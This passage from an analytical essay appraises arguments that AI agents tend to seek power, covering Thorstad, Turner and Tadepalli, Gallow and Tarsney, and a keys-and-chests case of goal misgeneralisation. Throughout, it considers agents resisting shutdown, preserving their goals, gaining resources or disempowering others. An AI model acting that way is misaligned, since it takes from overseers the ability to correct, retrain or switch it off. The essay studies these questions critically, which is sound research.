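Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most rearrangements now favour going there. This would imply that we can make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reject that conclusion, it is presumably because we think an agent would value all those ways of counting sheep about equally. But then the number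 of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. The two stations in one town raised the same difficulty. To know which outcomes to count separately, we have to know which differences the agent might care about, and we assumed that we know nothing about that.

Another objection is that real systems don't find the best possible way to earn reward. Turner and Tadepalli answer it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by extending the result to many procedures that fall short of the best. These procedures must be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. The argument still compares numbers of settings, though, and a training process may make some settings much more likely than others.

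### Drawing desires at random

Gallow assumes the orthogonality thesis and asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. Each way the world might turn out gets a utility. These utilities all have the same expected value, are symmetrically distributed around it, and are independent of one another. The agent may also care about how an outcome comes about, so no two acts lead to exactly the same world.

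Under these conditions, an agent with a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. If its only choice is whether to save itself or let itself be destroyed, we should give even odds to each. This is the stranger's choice with one outcome on each side.

With three or more acts, some are likelier than others. Suppose an act leads to one world for certain. Its expected utility is simply the utility of that world, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of several worlds, its expected utility is an average, and high and low values partly cancel. It is therefore less likely to be the best act on the list (and less likely to be the worst). If the utilities come from a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

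√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for an even chance of four worlds.

The resulting bias towards predictable acts can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. Each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% when there are three. Gallow sees no reason to think this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself much cleverer can't easily foresee what it will do afterwards, so the bias may even discourage self-improvement.

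Gallow finds two more biases when one choice leads to another. One is a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it will take the first prize only if that is its favourite of the ten, so nine times in ten it will wait. This bias is different from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again each time it survives. The bias favours roulette because the safe option leads to no further choices.

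The remaining bias supports Bostrom. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Keeping them gives it whichever of two worlds it now prefers, while changing them gives it a particular third world. If the utilities of the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three, just as the stranger takes the junction train. This calculation assumes that the agent judges the change by its present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could take suitable means to all its goals and still abandon one.

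### Which distribution?

A reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) objected in the comments that most random goals would favour gaining technology and resources early and using them later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin that way, but their results are less predictable, and Gallow didn't know which of these competing biases would be stronger. The reader then pointed out that we want to know about first steps, whereas the even odds apply to complete plans. Given any two complete plans, each may be equally likely to turn out better than the other, even if nearly all the plans that could turn out best begin with improving technology.

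The reader also gave an example that avoids both biases. Better technology leaves the agent with the same number of actions but lets each one change the world ten times as much. If similar states of the world have similar utilities, an agent that can make only small changes can reach only states about as good as the present one. Larger changes might lead to much better states, and the agent can decline any that would lead to worse ones, so most goals would favour technology. Gallow's conditions exclude this case, because they make the utilities of two nearly identical worlds as unrelated as those of two very different ones.

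Gallow asks critics of the random draw to say which distribution they would use instead. That is fair, but defenders of the random draw must justify their distribution too. Treating all utilities as independent is less neutral than it may look, because it describes a peculiar agent whose feelings about a world may change completely if one pebble moves. A distribution that gives similar worlds similar utilities is more realistic, but to write it down we have to decide which worlds the agent would regard as similar.

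### A wider range of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the argument with weaker assumptions. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is random, in the sense that an assignment of utilities to outcomes stays equally likely if the utilities are rearranged. It rules out only utility functions that make the agent indifferent among all outcomes, and it doesn't require the utilities to be independent.

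Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first, because no utility function makes the smaller range strictly better and some make the larger range better. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger one, because it can improve on the best lottery in the smaller range by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

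This gives some support to the claims about survival and information. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which has much the same effects as being dead, so survival adds to its range. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so receiving it never reduces the agent's range. But most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then neither option's range contains the other's.

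Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices in such cases. Suppose an agent can influence a draw among four possible prizes in one of two ways. It can strike out one prize, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance, or it can favour one prize, which gives that prize a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance.

| What the agent wants | Striking out a prize | Favouring a prize |
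|---|---|---|
| One prize has utility 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One prize has utility 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad prize, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good prize. Neither type favours a particular prize in advance, since the bad or good prize could be any of the four. We can't say which kind of influence a random agent would choose without knowing how common each type is, and we can't infer that from being equally ignorant about every prize.

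Tarsney's result is most informative about an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser would find this at least nearly as good as any other position, so we don't need to decide how to weight the possible goals. But an agent might still not seek such power if the attempt would require too great a sacrifice or be too risky, or if the agent could already expect something almost as good. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from the result where many agents limit one another's power, as people do now.

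An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. An agent that wants power has a reason to disempower others only if they want something different from what it wants and won't defer to it.

### Goals that come from somewhere

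None of these theorems show that the goals of actual AI systems are random. Tarsney says so explicitly. Turner and colleagues say that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power when their conditions hold, but add that designers usually try to specify a good one. (They also warn that this may be hard to do.)

Thorstad illustrates the difference with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements of the values rank a crime highest, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. We can't infer how often upbringing, or training, produces a kind of goal from how often it appears in a list of possible goals.

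We might account for training by counting only the goals that would have led to good behaviour during training, and treating those as equally likely. That is an improvement, but it assumes that training doesn't favour some of these goals over others. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its mistake was closely related to what its designers had rewarded, which we would not expect if its goal had been drawn at random from all those compatible with good behaviour in training.

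Thorstad thinks that failures of this kind become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, and that language models already understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that the model could recognise the moral problem, but an answer to a question is weak evidence of how a system would act. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the opposite view, that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. The disagreement is about what training does, and Gallow is right that we can settle it only by studying the desires AI systems actually have.

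Power can be useful for a goal that wasn't chosen at random. An agent that wanted as many keys as possible, and could plan far enough ahead, would have a reason to avoid being switched off while there were keys left to collect. An agent that wanted only the ten keys in front of it would have no such reason once it had them. We can work this out for each goal without considering other goals, but we need evidence about how the agent was trained and what it does to know which goal it has.
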